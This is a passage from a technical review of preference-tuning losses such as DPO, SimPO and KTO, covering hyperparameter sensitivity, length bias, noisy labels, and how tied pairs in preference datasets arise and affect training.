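| Llama 3.1 8B, Arena-Hard (win rate) | 19.0 | 21.5 | 17.3 | 0.003 | 1 |
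| Qwen2.5 7B, six maths tests (accuracy) | 30.2 | 28.9 | 28.4 | 0.1 | 20 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, six maths tests (accuracy) | 32.8 | 31.5 | 30.8 | 0.05 | 20 |

The summarisation test used 500 posts, so each figure has a margin of error of about 2.5 points, and the three losses performed about equally well. On Arena-Hard, SimPO leads DPO by 2.5 points, a third of the largest lead Meng and colleagues reported there, and the two confidence intervals overlap.

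In mathematics, DPO was ahead of SimPO by about 1.3 points at both model sizes, more than three times the standard deviation across random seeds. Most of the gap at 14 billion parameters comes from one test, MinervaMath, on which DPO scored 23.7% and SimPO 18.2%. SimPO's best β was the largest value tried, so a wider search might have improved its result.

The eight losses did not include KTO, but they did include APO-Zero, a close variant that applies KTO's loss to both answers in a pair, with equal weights and the reference point fixed at zero. APO-Zero did best on the summaries and trailed DPO in the other three rows. It is an imperfect substitute for KTO, whose score fell by 4.0 points on GSM8K and 3.6 on BIG-Bench Hard when Ethayarajh and colleagues removed the reference point.

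Gorbatovski and colleagues attribute most of the remaining differences to whether a loss is pairwise or pointwise. A pairwise loss, such as DPO's or SimPO's, depends only on the gap between the two answers' scores. A pointwise loss, such as APO-Zero's or KTO's, pushes the chosen answer's score up and the rejected answer's down separately. On Arena-Hard with the 8-billion-parameter model, all four pairwise losses beat all four pointwise ones. If the type of loss made no difference, that would happen about one time in 70.

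Gorbatovski and colleagues' proposed explanation is that pointwise losses waste some of the model's capacity. Suppose training raises the log-ratios of both answers to a prompt by 5. DPO's loss does not change, because the gap between the log-ratios is the same, but a pointwise loss does, so training adjusts their overall level as well as the order of the answers. The researchers suggest that this does little harm on easy tasks, where the model has capacity to spare, or on very hard ones, where neither type of loss works well. They found the clearest differences on tasks of intermediate difficulty. The explanation is still a hypothesis, which they tested mainly on very small networks.

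As the table shows, a comparison can easily mislead if β is poorly tuned. Across all six set-ups, the best β for DPO ranged from 0.003 to 0.1. A researcher who kept the common default of 0.1 for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model would use more than 30 times the best value. Tuning β can also improve results more than changing the loss. For ASFT, one of the pointwise losses, tuning added 8.3 points on AlpacaEval 2, which is more than SimPO's largest reported lead over DPO on that benchmark.

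The learning rate causes a similar problem. Ethayarajh and colleagues used DPO's default rate for every loss in most of their experiments. That rate is usually too low for KTO, so their main comparison may have understated KTO's performance.

Repeated runs gave a similar result to the equal searches. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026) tested 20 variants of DPO on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, training each variant five times. The choice of loss changed results by about 1 percentage point, the broader type of training by about 10, and the size of the model by about 50. The ranking of methods also changed with model size.

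Among the methods that use a reference policy, which SimPO does not, scores differed by up to 0.7 points at 0.5 billion parameters and 1.2 points at 1.5 billion. DPO's score on one test had a standard deviation of 0.6 points across three seeds, so a one-point lead from a single run of each loss is weak evidence that one loss is better.

### Answer length and the choice of test

Model judges tend to favour longer answers, so a loss that makes answers longer can raise the win rate without making them better. AlpacaEval 2 therefore has a second score, the length-controlled win rate, which estimates what the win rate would be if the two answers were equally long.

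This correction can change which loss comes out ahead. With Mistral 7B, Gorbatovski and colleagues compared SimPO with IPO, a variant of DPO that pulls the gap between log-ratios towards a fixed target:

| Test | IPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 24.5 | 23.1 |
| AlpacaEval 2, uncorrected | 21.8 | 23.3 |
| Arena-Hard | 15.9 | 22.3 |

IPO leads only on the length-controlled score. SimPO leads on Arena-Hard by more than the noise, and its lead on the uncorrected score is too small to distinguish from noise. Which loss looks better therefore depends on the test used.

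Liu and colleagues describe excessively long answers as a particular problem for DPO. Some researchers penalise length directly, while others divide the reward by length, as SimPO does. Length-normalised DPO also divides by length but keeps DPO's reference policy, so an answer's reward becomes β × ρ / |y|. The invented pair from the previous section had log-ratios of +2 over 100 tokens and −1 over 50 tokens. Per token, these are +0.02 and −0.02, so the two answers now have equal weight.

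Whether a model or a program scores the answers also matters. SimPO's best results come from chat benchmarks judged by a model. In mathematics, where a program can check the final answer, it usually does worse than DPO. Gorbatovski and colleagues found this at both model sizes, and so did Yu and colleagues on MATH. In the survey by Liu and colleagues, SimPO scored below DPO in mathematics on three of the four starting models, though by at most 1.4 points. SimPO may do worse in mathematics because its emphasis on average log-probability suits style better than exact reasoning, but none of these comparisons tests that.

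### Does KTO do better when labels are noisy?

Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest that, on paired data, DPO should do better than KTO if the labels contain little noise and few contradictions, and worse if they contain enough of either, since KTO largely ignores examples that the policy gets badly wrong. The researchers believe that most public preference datasets, including UltraFeedback, are noisy in this sense, and that this helps explain KTO's good results on them.

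Later results on UltraFeedback only partly support the rule. KTO beat DPO on the survey's two base models but lost to it on the two instruct models, and APO-Zero lost to DPO on Arena-Hard. The rule could explain these losses only if the new answers for the instruct models had much cleaner labels, which nobody has shown, and if APO-Zero's lack of a reference point made its results a poor predictor of KTO's.

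The reasoning problems that Yu and colleagues used have known answers, so labels based on those answers should contain little noise, and the rule predicts that DPO will win. DPO won clearly on MATH, but KTO won on GSM8K and on two tests of general knowledge, and the two methods' overall averages were nearly identical.

In *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025) studied a different kind of flawed data. They trained Llama models of 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters on nine datasets, each with a misleading pattern in either 10% or 90% of the examples. In one dataset, the chosen answers to questions about a document contained a date whether or not the question called for one, so a model could learn that answers with dates are better.

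Heavier contamination did not favour KTO. Averaged over the three model sizes, KTO beat DPO on three of the nine datasets at 10% contamination and again on three at 90%. In two cases where the extra contamination did most harm to KTO, DPO held up better:

| Misleading pattern | KTO at 10% | KTO at 90% | DPO at 10% | DPO at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen answer to a document question is always "no answer" | 30.7 | 20.0 | 30.9 | 28.4 |
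| Correct answer to a maths problem is always between 1 and 5 | 80.0 | 75.1 | 78.7 | 77.9 |

Much of the first drop comes from the 8-billion-parameter model, whose accuracy fell to 6.9% with KTO. Shuieh and colleagues did not tune the settings (β was 0.1 for both losses), so a single bad run may explain part of the result.

The choice between preference tuning and supervised fine-tuning made a much larger difference. On maths problems with a misleading word in 10% of the examples, DPO reached 77.5% and supervised fine-tuning 55.1%. On document questions with a similar flaw, supervised fine-tuning led, 46.6% to 30.5%.

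This is not a direct test of the KTO rule, which concerns labels that are wrong at random or contradict one another. The misleading patterns here are consistent and all push the model in the same direction (the later section on balanced labels covers the theory of such features). A direct test would flip a known share of the labels, retune both losses at each noise level, and check whether KTO overtakes DPO at some point. None of the comparisons above did this, so the rule remains a plausible prediction from the shape of the two losses.

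The advice about data format has better support. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend KTO when the feedback consists of ratings of single answers, particularly if the numbers of good and bad ratings are very unequal. Before training Llama 7B with KTO, they discarded up to 90% of the good answers and raised the weight on the rest to compensate. KTO still did better than DPO trained on all the pairs.

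### What developers use

DPO is still the usual choice. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) describes it as the most widely adopted preference-tuning method, and it fits the many public datasets that consist of pairs.

Developers of open models often make small changes to DPO. For Llama 3, Meta added a term to keep the chosen answers probable, which the original loss does not ensure. For Tülu 3, the Allen Institute for AI compared several methods, including standard DPO and SimPO, and chose length-normalised DPO.

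Researchers who need a preference loss for some other purpose also tend to choose DPO. *Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization* (2026), a study of how to match a user's writing style, first compared DPO with KTO and three other losses on two tasks of writing Amazon reviews. None of the alternatives consistently beat DPO, and several did noticeably worse on measures of overlap with the real review. The study used standard DPO for the rest of its experiments.

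Having settled on a loss, some groups have turned to selecting better pairs. *When Data is the Algorithm* kept DPO and its training procedure fixed, scored the answers in several public datasets, and selected pairs by quality and by whether the scores agreed with the labels. The resulting mixture, UltraMix, was smaller than some of the individual datasets but produced better models across a range of benchmarks.

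## Where do ties come from, and how common are they?

UltraFeedback, the dataset behind many of the comparisons so far, contains pairs in which the labelled winner scored no higher than the loser. *TODO* (Guo, Yin et al., 2025) gives an example from the binarised version, which has one chosen and one rejected answer per prompt. The prompt asks what Ninette de Valois did professionally, and both answers describe a dancer and choreographer who founded the Royal Ballet in London. They list these roles in a different order, and one ends with "Confidence: 95%". GPT-4 scored both 8.5, but the dataset labels the answer with the confidence statement as chosen, so a model trained on this pair may learn little except to state its confidence.

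### What researchers call a tie

The simplest kind of tie occurs when a person reports no preference between two answers. Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors write a prompt and vote on the answers of two anonymous models, has a button for this. One visitor asked for the height of Mount Everest. One model gave the figure in a single sentence, while the other added the mountain's location, the origin of its name and its appeal to climbers. Although the two texts are not much alike, both answer the question, and the visitor saw no obvious difference between them.

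In scored data, two answers tie when they have the same score. UltraFeedback's score is a weighted combination of ratings for helpfulness, truthfulness, honesty and how well the answer expresses uncertainty, so answers with different strengths can tie. If the weights are equal and the other ratings match, an answer rated 5 for helpfulness and 3 for honesty ties with one rated 3 for helpfulness and 5 for honesty, although a user who cares mainly about honesty would prefer the second.

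Disagreement between annotators can also look like indifference. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025) asked three to five annotators to compare each pair on a scale from −3 to 3. Judgements of −1, −1 and 1 average −0.33, which rounds to 0, even though none of the three annotators thought the answers were equal. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) keeps such splits as fractions in its experiments, so 0.5 means the judges were evenly divided.

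Automatic metrics rarely produce exact ties because their scores have many decimal places, so researchers have to decide how small a gap counts as a tie. Chen and colleagues, for instance, treated the two closest-scoring translations of each sentence as a tie, so their tied pairs are close only relative to the other translations of that sentence.

Two answers can also tie because both are correct. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), a successor to RewardBench, includes 102 such questions, for example "Name a color of the rainbow". A good reward model should score every correct answer above every wrong one. The gap between the lowest-scoring correct answer and the highest-scoring wrong one should also be larger than the spread of scores among the correct answers. The leading models scored between about 67 and 91 on this part of the test.

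*Selective Tie Learning* (2026) defines ties more narrowly, as pairs whose answers differ only in spurious features. The Ninette de Valois pair comes close to this definition, if stating a confidence level does not make an answer better.

### Tie rates in preference data

Guo and colleagues counted pairs with identical scores in UltraFeedback, which has four answers to each of about 64,000 prompts. That gives six possible pairs per prompt and 383,000 in all, of which 17.0% (roughly 65,000) are tied. The rate is lower in the binarised version, at 12.1%, probably because the chosen answer normally has the top score, which rules out ties between two weaker answers.

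Guo and colleagues report a tie rate of 29.4% for the LMSYS Chatbot Arena conversations, an early release of about 33,000 votes. That figure seems to combine two labels that *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (2026) describes in the release, one for a tie and another for a tie in which both answers are bad. In a sample of Chatbot Arena votes used in *DIAL* (2026), 10.5% were plain ties and 19.3% were "both bad", for a total of 29.8%. If the full release has a similar split, about a third of its reported ties are plain ties.

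Tie rates are also high in larger and newer collections. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analyses 1.8 million Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024. *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets* (2025) covers 5,103 single-turn votes from Search Arena, released in 2025, where the competing models can search the web.

| Data | Judge | Tie | Both bad |
|---|---|---|---|
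| UltraFeedback | GPT-4 scores | 17.0% | No such label |
| UltraFeedback, binarised | GPT-4 scores | 12.1% | No such label |
| LMSYS Chatbot Arena conversations | Website visitors | 29.4%, apparently including "both bad" | |
| Arena votes, 2023–24 | Website visitors | 18.7% | 17.0% |
| Search Arena, 2025 | Website visitors | 20.5% | 11.4% |

The French government's arena, Compar:IA, also lets users declare a tie. Its consolidated 2026 release has about 208,000 human reactions, but *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) analyzes only votes with a winner.

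Researchers disagree about what makes a tie likely. According to *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026), the median tie rate is 11.4% across pairs of Arena models and 21.1% across pairs in which neither model has a clear lead. In *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, however, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found almost no link between ties and the closeness of two models' ratings. Ties in their data depended more on the question. They were 37% more likely on the questions GPT-4.1 rated easiest and 35% more likely on those it rated most objective.

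Part of the conflict may come from how ties are defined. Tang and colleagues put the share of draws at 30–40% in three arena datasets, one of them Search Arena. That range fits the combined share of ties and "both bad" votes in the table better than the share of ties alone. Two models of very different ability can both fail on a hard prompt, so counting "both bad" votes as ties would weaken any link between ties and similar ratings.

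### "Both bad" is a different judgement

Voters choose a tie by comparing two answers with each other, but they choose "both bad" by comparing the answers with a standard. Chen, Zheng and Zhu describe a voter who rejects both answers when neither reaches a minimum acceptable quality. If the minimum is 6, the voter rejects answers with a quality of 5 and 2, although one is much better than the other.

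Their data suggest that such cases are common. In repeated comparisons of the same two unchanged models, the share of "both bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month while the share of ties stayed about the same, so the extra "both bad" votes replaced votes for one of the answers. Many of these voters could probably have said which answer was better, so a dataset that merges "both bad" with "tie" will treat some clear pairs as ties. Its tie ratio will also rise as people become harder to please, even if the answers are no more alike.

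Arenas and researchers differ in how they handle "tie" and "both bad" votes. Chatbot Arena, then called LMArena, kept the two labels separate in its July 2025 release of 140,000 conversations (LMArena, 2025). Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena 140K* scores those votes as 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss or "both bad". The ranking in *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) excludes "both bad" votes and counts a tie as half a win for each model. The arena in Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* offers "both good" and "both bad" buttons instead of a plain tie button.

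DPO could not use this distinction even if the dataset preserved it, because its loss depends only on the reward margin d. Suppose the policy has made two excellent answers more likely, each with a log-ratio of +3, and two useless answers less likely, each with a log-ratio of −3. Both pairs have d = 0, so they have the same loss, and swapping the log-ratios between the pairs would not change it. It would be useful to make both answers in a "both bad" pair less likely, but the loss does not reward that.

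Adding a third outcome for ties doesn't solve this problem if the loss still depends only on d. Guo and colleagues point out that this dependence is hard to avoid in methods derived from DPO's reward formula, because the term β log Z(x) cancels only in the difference between two rewards. SimPO has no such term, but its loss also uses only a difference. KTO can preserve the distinction if both answers are labelled bad. The labels would still depend on when people voted, since a "both bad" vote from 2024 reflects a stricter standard than one from 2023.

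### The same answers can have very different tie ratios

*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) had GPT-5 judge 7,000 pairs of answers in two ways. 59.8% of the pairs tied when GPT-5 scored each answer separately from 0 to 100, but only 3.9% tied when it saw both answers together and could choose either one or a tie. The 0-to-100 scale allows 101 whole-number scores, but GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores.

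GPT-5 could detect a difference between the answers in most of the pairs it tied when scoring them separately. It gave equal scores to both answers in 3,662 pairs where the dataset's reference scores favoured one. When it compared the answers directly, it picked a winner in 97.9% of these pairs and agreed with the reference 78.5% of the time. Its accuracy was 94.1% where the reference gap was large but only 66.3% where it was small, so direct comparison produces fewer ties partly because GPT-5 guesses on close pairs.

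Human ratings show the same effect. Wang and colleagues asked annotators to rate each answer's helpfulness on a five-point scale and to compare the two answers. When the helpfulness ratings were equal, annotators still consistently preferred one answer in 45.5% of cases.

The choice of judge can affect the tie rate as much as the scale does. *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models* (2026) uses 13,952 comparisons of arguments, which people judged separately on logic, rhetoric and dialectic. The human judges declared ties in 14% to 18% of cases. Mistral 7B, a small model, declared up to 92% of the same comparisons tied when instructed to reason step by step. Larger models declared fewer ties. Giving the models a few worked examples also reduced ties, but they then tended to favour one of the two arguments more strongly. In *DIAL*, most judges declared between 6.6% and 11.1%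 of pairs tied, but one declared over 50% tied.

UltraFeedback's 17.0% tie rate therefore depends on GPT-4's scoring as well as on the answers. Another judge would tie different pairs, and a finer scale would probably separate many of the pairs GPT-4 scored equally.

### How developers remove ties, and at what cost

Wang and colleagues forbade ties during annotation. They gave annotators six degrees of preference and an option for pairs in which neither answer was valid, but no option for "equally good". They wanted annotators to look for small differences instead of avoiding a choice. Even so, 22% of samples were effectively ties because the annotators' judgements averaged to about zero. The researchers dropped these samples before training.

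For the DPO stage of Llama 3, Meta removed ties after annotation, keeping only pairs in which annotators had rated the chosen answer "better" or "significantly better" than the rejected one. Alibaba's Qwen2 team avoided most ties when building the pairs. They sampled several answers to each prompt from the current policy, then used a reward model to pick the best and the worst. With eight answers, for example, this method uses one of the 28 possible pairs. It can still produce a tie on an easy prompt, where the worst answer may be as good as the best.

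Removing ties gives more reliable labels. Wang and colleagues measured agreement between annotators with Cohen's κ, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. It rose from 0.489 to 0.843 when they kept the three most similar judgements for each pair and removed pairs with widely scattered judgements. Removing pairs whose judgements averaged zero raised it slightly, to 0.878. Some of this improvement comes simply from removing the pairs that people disagree about. The stronger argument for removing ties is that Chen and colleagues got better task performance from DPO without tied pairs.

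Discarding ties wastes money, because a tied judgement costs as much to collect as any other. It can also change the mix of prompts. If 35% of votes on most questions were ties, Tang and colleagues' estimate implies a rate of about 48% on the easiest questions. Discarding ties would then keep 65% of the votes on most questions but only 52% on the easiest, so harder prompts would make up a larger share of the training set.

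Discarding ties also loses the information they contain. Chen and colleagues quote a 1967 paper by the statisticians Rao and Kupper, who objected that a statistical model that doesn't allow ties ignores part of what the judges reported. In the rainbow example, a tie between "red" and "green" would show that neither colour is the better answer. If the dataset contains only pairs of a right and a wrong colour, the language model can learn to avoid wrong answers, but the labels don't discourage it from answering "red" every time.

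## What happens when a tied pair is trained on as if one answer had won?

DPO and SimPO can train on tied pairs if one answer in each pair is labelled "chosen". Chen and colleagues found that adding such pairs to DPO's training data for translation and summarisation usually kept the policy closer to the reference policy and made it somewhat worse at the task. Guo and colleagues, who also tested SimPO and KTO, mostly found changes too small to distinguish from chance.

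### The push towards an arbitrary winner

When the policy's implicit rewards for two tied answers are equal (d = 0), DPO still gives the pair a weight of 0.5 and pushes the policy towards whichever answer is labelled "chosen". SimPO's target margin makes this first push stronger.

Tied pairs can take up a growing share of the training signal. Suppose 20% of the pairs in a dataset are ties. At DPO's first step every pair has a weight of 0.5, so the ties have 20% of the total weight. Later, the clear pairs might reach a margin of 2, where the weight is 0.12, while the ties keep a margin near zero and a weight near 0.5 because their labels follow no pattern that the policy can learn. The ties would then have about 51% of the total weight.

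Much of that weight may cancel out. If the labels on ties are unrelated to the text, one pair may push the policy towards longer answers and the next towards shorter ones, which mainly adds noise to the updates. If the labelled winners tend to share some feature, such as a stated confidence level, the pushes add up and the policy learns that feature. How the winner is chosen therefore matters, but Guo and colleagues do not say how they chose it. *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better* proposes labelling ties at random or in both directions as a remedy.

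### Why ties can act as regularisation

When a share p of people prefer the first answer, DPO's best margin, log(p / (1 − p)), can be rewritten as a statement about the best policy:

π*(y₁ | x) / π*(y₂ | x) = [π_ref(y₁ | x) / π_ref(y₂ | x)] × (p / (1 − p))^(1/β)

The last factor is the amount by which training should multiply the reference policy's odds between the two answers.

| Share preferring the first answer | β = 0.1 | β = 0.5 | β = 1 |
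|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 55% | 7.4 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| 60% | 58 | 2.3 | 1.5 |
| 90% | 3.5 billion | 81 | 9 |

When each answer has a 50% chance of being preferred, the factor is 1 for every β, so the best policy keeps the reference policy's odds. Chen and colleagues conclude that tied pairs regularise training, meaning they hold the policy near its starting point. Half of the pairs in their translation data are ties, and for those pairs the best policy would leave the odds unchanged.

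The result explains the direction of the effect better than its size. It assumes that each answer in a tied pair is labelled the winner half the time, but a dataset normally contains each tied pair once, with one winner. The policy stays near d = 0 only if it learns from many similar pairs with opposing labels. A large model that sees the same pairs several times may memorise the individual labels.

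The table also shows that when β is small, even a near-tie moves the ideal policy far from the reference policy. A 55% preference multiplies the odds by 7.4 at β = 0.1 and would multiply them by about 500 million at β = 0.01, the value Guo and colleagues used for DPO. Training stops long before the policy gets that far, but at such a low β the ideal policy is close to the reference policy only on pairs that are almost exactly even.

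The formula determines the odds between two answers but not the probability of either. The KL divergence depends on everything the policy generates, so experiments are needed to determine whether ties reduce it.

### Replacing clear pairs with ties

Guo and colleagues compared the four losses on a Mistral 7B model that had already undergone supervised fine-tuning on conversations. They built two training sets of 20,000 pairs each from UltraFeedback, one with no ties and one in which 20% of the pairs had equal GPT-4 scores. They sampled the pairs so that each prompt source, such as school-style questions or chat logs, kept its original share.

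Their second dataset, Chatarena, contains human judgements on conversations in 96 languages. Ties naturally make up 17% of its pairs, and they again compared a set of 20,000 pairs at that ratio with a tie-free set of the same size. For each dataset, they measured preference accuracy on 1,500 other pairs. The UltraFeedback test pairs all had a clear winner. They took the settings for each loss from earlier papers instead of tuning them again for data with ties.

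| Preference accuracy (%) | UltraFeedback, no ties | UltraFeedback, 20% ties | Chatarena, no ties | Chatarena, 17% ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 76.40 | 75.00 | 77.47 | 76.33 |
| SimPO | 77.80 | 76.35 | 76.27 | 76.33 |
| KTO | 73.80 | 74.27 | 74.80 | 74.80 |
| ODPO | 76.78 | Not run | Not run | Not run |

When the UltraFeedback set included ties, DPO lost 1.4 points, SimPO lost about as much, and KTO gained 0.5. On Chatarena, DPO lost 1.1 points, while SimPO and KTO barely changed.

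An accuracy of 76% on 1,500 pairs has a standard error of √(0.76 × 0.24 / 1500), or about 1.1 percentage points. If the two accuracies were independent, their difference would have a standard error of about 1.6 points, so none of the changes above would be distinguishable from sampling noise.

The test is somewhat more sensitive than that, because both models rank the same 1,500 pairs. DPO's drop in accuracy on UltraFeedback amounts to 21 pairs. That drop would be significant at the usual 5% level if the two models disagreed on fewer than roughly 115 pairs, but Guo and colleagues don't report how many they disagreed on. They also give only one figure per setting, so readers can't tell how much a second training run would differ. DPO's accuracy fell on both datasets, which makes a small real drop more plausible than either result alone would.

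The gaps between loss functions are larger than the changes due to ties. On tie-free UltraFeedback, SimPO led KTO by 4.0 points, or about 2.6 standard errors. KTO also trailed DPO by about 2.6 points on both tie-free datasets, which suggests a real difference but doesn't establish it. With ties, KTO's gap to DPO shrank to 0.7 points on UltraFeedback and 1.5 on Chatarena, but those changes are again within the noise.

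The MT-Bench scores, with GPT-4o as judge, are less consistent:

| MT-Bench (1 to 10) | UltraFeedback, no ties | UltraFeedback, 20% ties | Chatarena, no ties | Chatarena, 17% ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 5.94 | 5.55 | 5.50 | 5.71 |
| SimPO | 5.56 | 5.69 | 5.21 | 5.28 |
| KTO | 5.63 | 5.61 | 5.47 | 5.53 |
| ODPO | 5.95 | Not run | Not run | Not run |

DPO's MT-Bench score fell by 0.39 on UltraFeedback, the largest change, but rose by 0.21 on Chatarena. Each score averages 160 marks. If individual marks have a standard deviation of 2.5, which is a guess, the difference between two independent scores has a standard error of about 0.28, so neither change is convincing. SimPO's accuracy on UltraFeedback fell with ties, while its MT-Bench score rose.

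### What the KTO and ODPO results can show

Guo and colleagues do not state how they labelled tied answers for KTO, which needs a good or bad label for each answer. They may have marked one answer good and the other bad, in which case KTO was trained on an arbitrary winner, much as DPO was. Or they may have given both answers the same label.

Marking both answers good would also have changed the balance of the data. The 16,000 clear pairs supply 16,000 good and 16,000 bad answers, and the 4,000 ties would add 8,000 good ones. The ratio of good to bad would then be 1.5, the upper end of the range that Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend when the two weights are equal. Marking both answers bad would give a ratio of 0.67, below that range.

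KTO's tolerance of noisy labels does not necessarily explain its steady scores. KTO gives less weight only to answers far from its reference point, and early in training both answers in a tied pair are usually close to it, so KTO does not automatically ignore them. The steady scores are also within the noise, and without knowing the labelling rule, nobody can tell which treatment of ties they support.

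ODPO needs answers with different scores, which neither the UltraFeedback ties nor the Chatarena labels provide, so its only result is on tie-free UltraFeedback. There it beat DPO by 0.4 points of accuracy and 0.01 on MT-Bench, which is effectively no difference.

### DPO with 0% to 30% ties

To test whether more ties do more harm, Guo and colleagues trained Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B with DPO at four tie ratios, again with 20,000 UltraFeedback pairs each time and three passes over the data. The six-test average below covers multiple-choice tests of common sense, science and general knowledge. GPT-4 Turbo judged the MT-Bench responses in this experiment.

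| DPO result | No ties | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, six-test average | 66.24 | 70.58 | 70.78 | 65.57 |
| Mistral, RewardBench | 71.03 | 71.87 | 71.66 | 69.23 |
| Mistral, MT-Bench | 6.46 | 6.35 | 6.20 | 6.14 |
| Llama 3, six-test average | 70.75 | 70.68 | 70.42 | 70.52 |
| Llama 3, RewardBench | 74.96 | 74.45 | 74.95 | 74.59 |
| Llama 3, MT-Bench | 6.69 | 6.52 | 6.73 | 6.71 |

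Mistral's average score across six tests rises by more than four points when ties replace 10% of the clear pairs, stays at that level at 20%, and drops by more than five points at 30%. These swings are too large to be explained by the limited number of test questions. On HellaSwag, which has about 10,000 questions on how a passage continues, the score rises from 73.55% with no ties to 79.04% with 10% ties, and the standard error of each score is only about 0.4 points.

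Ties may not have caused this difference. The DPO model trained without ties scored 3.1 points below the fine-tuned model it started from (69.33), while a model trained without ties using a tie-aware loss scored 71.02. An unlucky or poorly tuned DPO run would explain this better than a benefit from ties. Llama 3 also shows no similar difference, as its four averages are within 0.33 points of each other. Repeated runs at each tie ratio would show whether ties had an effect.

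The best evidence of gradual harm is Mistral's MT-Bench score, which falls at every step, by 0.32 in total. But four scores in random order would fall at every step about one time in 24, and Llama 3's scores show no trend. The choice of judge changes the score more than the ties do. Tie-free DPO on Mistral scored 6.46 with GPT-4 Turbo as judge and 5.94 with GPT-4o in the comparison of four losses, a gap of 0.52.

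RewardBench's averages mask opposite changes in chat and reasoning accuracy. With 30% ties instead of none, accuracy on its 358 ordinary chat pairs fell from 91.3% to 85.8% for Mistral and from 93.3% to 89.4% for Llama 3. Accuracy on its reasoning pairs rose from 72.4% to 75.0% for Mistral and from 84.2% to 87.0% for Llama 3. The same pattern in two models is more persuasive than a single change of this size, but Guo and colleagues don't explain it, and it appears only when 0% is compared with 30%. At 10% ties, both models had slightly higher chat accuracy than without ties.

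All of these runs used 20,000 pairs in total, so a set with 30% ties had only 14,000 clear pairs. Any harm could come from training on ties or from having fewer clear pairs. Guo and colleagues also found that DPO's reward margin grew more slowly at higher tie ratios. Either cause could produce this effect.

### Adding ties to a fixed set of clear pairs

Chen and colleagues compared training on the same clear pairs with and without tied pairs. For translation, they used BLOOMZ-mt-7b, a multilingual model with 7 billion parameters, to generate many translations of each source sentence. BLEURT, an automatic metric, scored each one against a human translation. The highest-scoring and lowest-scoring translations formed the clear pair. The two non-identical translations with the closest scores formed the tied pair, and the higher-scoring one was labeled the winner, so the labels on ties reflected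 a tiny difference in score rather than chance.

The number of translations per sentence is 32 in the 2024 version of the paper but eight in Chen and colleagues' 2025 conference slides. More samples would make both kinds of pair more extreme, because the best and worst translations would be further apart and the closest two would be more alike.

For summarisation, Chen and colleagues used Pythia 2.8B and TL;DR, a public set of human comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. The pairs had no scores, so they first trained a DPO model on the whole set and computed its reward margin for every pair. For each post, they treated the pair with the smallest margin as a tie. This gave about 14,000 ties, or 15.3% of the data. Here the "clear only" set is the original dataset without these ties.

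Using a DPO model to identify ties might misclassify some pairs, because a small margin could mean that the model failed to learn a real preference. To check this, Chen and colleagues swapped the winner and loser in every tied pair and trained again at β = 0.3. If the labels had reflected real preferences, reversing them should have made the policy worse. The policy's summaries beat human-written ones 58.6% of the time with the original labels and 60.9% with the reversed ones, a difference of six summaries out of 256. This result is consistent with the pairs being close to even, although one run can rule out only a large effect.

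They trained each version with many values of β and recorded task performance and KL divergence. The table gives the best score for each task. They judged summaries with PairRM, a reward model that ranked systems much as GPT-4 did.

| Task | Before DPO | Clear pairs only | Clear and tied pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese to English (BLEURT) | 61.6 | 67.1 | 66.6 |
| French to English (BLEURT) | 74.8 | 76.5 | 76.4 |
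| Summaries (win rate against human-written ones, %) | 37.5 | 71.5 | 69.5 |

The first row excludes one run whose high BLEURT score was misleading. DPO with ties kept most of the improvement in each task. On Chinese to English, ties reduced the 5.5-point BLEURT gain by 0.5 points. The reduction looks larger on COMET, another translation metric, which was not used to choose the pairs. From a starting point of 77.9, the best COMET score was 81.3 without ties and 80.6 with them, so ties reduced the gain by about a fifth. The French-to-English difference is negligible, and that training set had only about 800 pairs.

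A win rate measured on 256 summaries has a standard error of about 3 points, so the 2-point gap between the best summarisation runs is weak evidence by itself. Comparing runs at equal β is more informative. The policy trained with ties had the lower win rate at all six values of β used for both datasets, by 4.1 points on average. The six comparisons share the same test posts, so they are not fully independent, but the pattern is hard to attribute to chance.

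### Lower KL divergence, for better and worse

Adding ties lowered the KL divergence in 19 of the 22 comparisons at equal β. The effect was strongest for Chinese-to-English translation, where half the training pairs were ties. The rows below include two of the three exceptions.

| Task and β | KL, clear only | KL, with ties | Score, clear only | Score, with ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese to English, 0.3 | 62.9 | 26.2 | 66.4 | 66.6 |
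| Chinese to English, 0.7 | 44.1 | 13.3 | 66.7 | 66.4 |
| French to English, 0.5 | 16.7 | 22.0 | 76.2 | 76.3 |
| French to English, 1.5 | 10.7 | 6.3 | 76.5 | 76.3 |
| Summaries, 0.1 | 26.8 | 17.2 | 62.5 | 57.4 |
| Summaries, 0.5 | 5.8 | 7.6 | 59.0 | 57.8 |

These figures support the prediction from the ideal policy. They don't show that ties are a good way to regularise, since a developer can also reduce the divergence by raising β. At a similar divergence from the reference policy, DPO with ties usually did worse. For Chinese to English, DPO without ties scored 67.1 at a divergence of 29, while DPO with ties scored 66.6 at 26. For summaries, DPO without ties won 63.7% of comparisons at a divergence of 10, while DPO with ties won 57.4% at 17. The difference disappears for summarisation policies very close to the reference policy, where both versions won 58% to 59% at divergences of about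 4 to 6.

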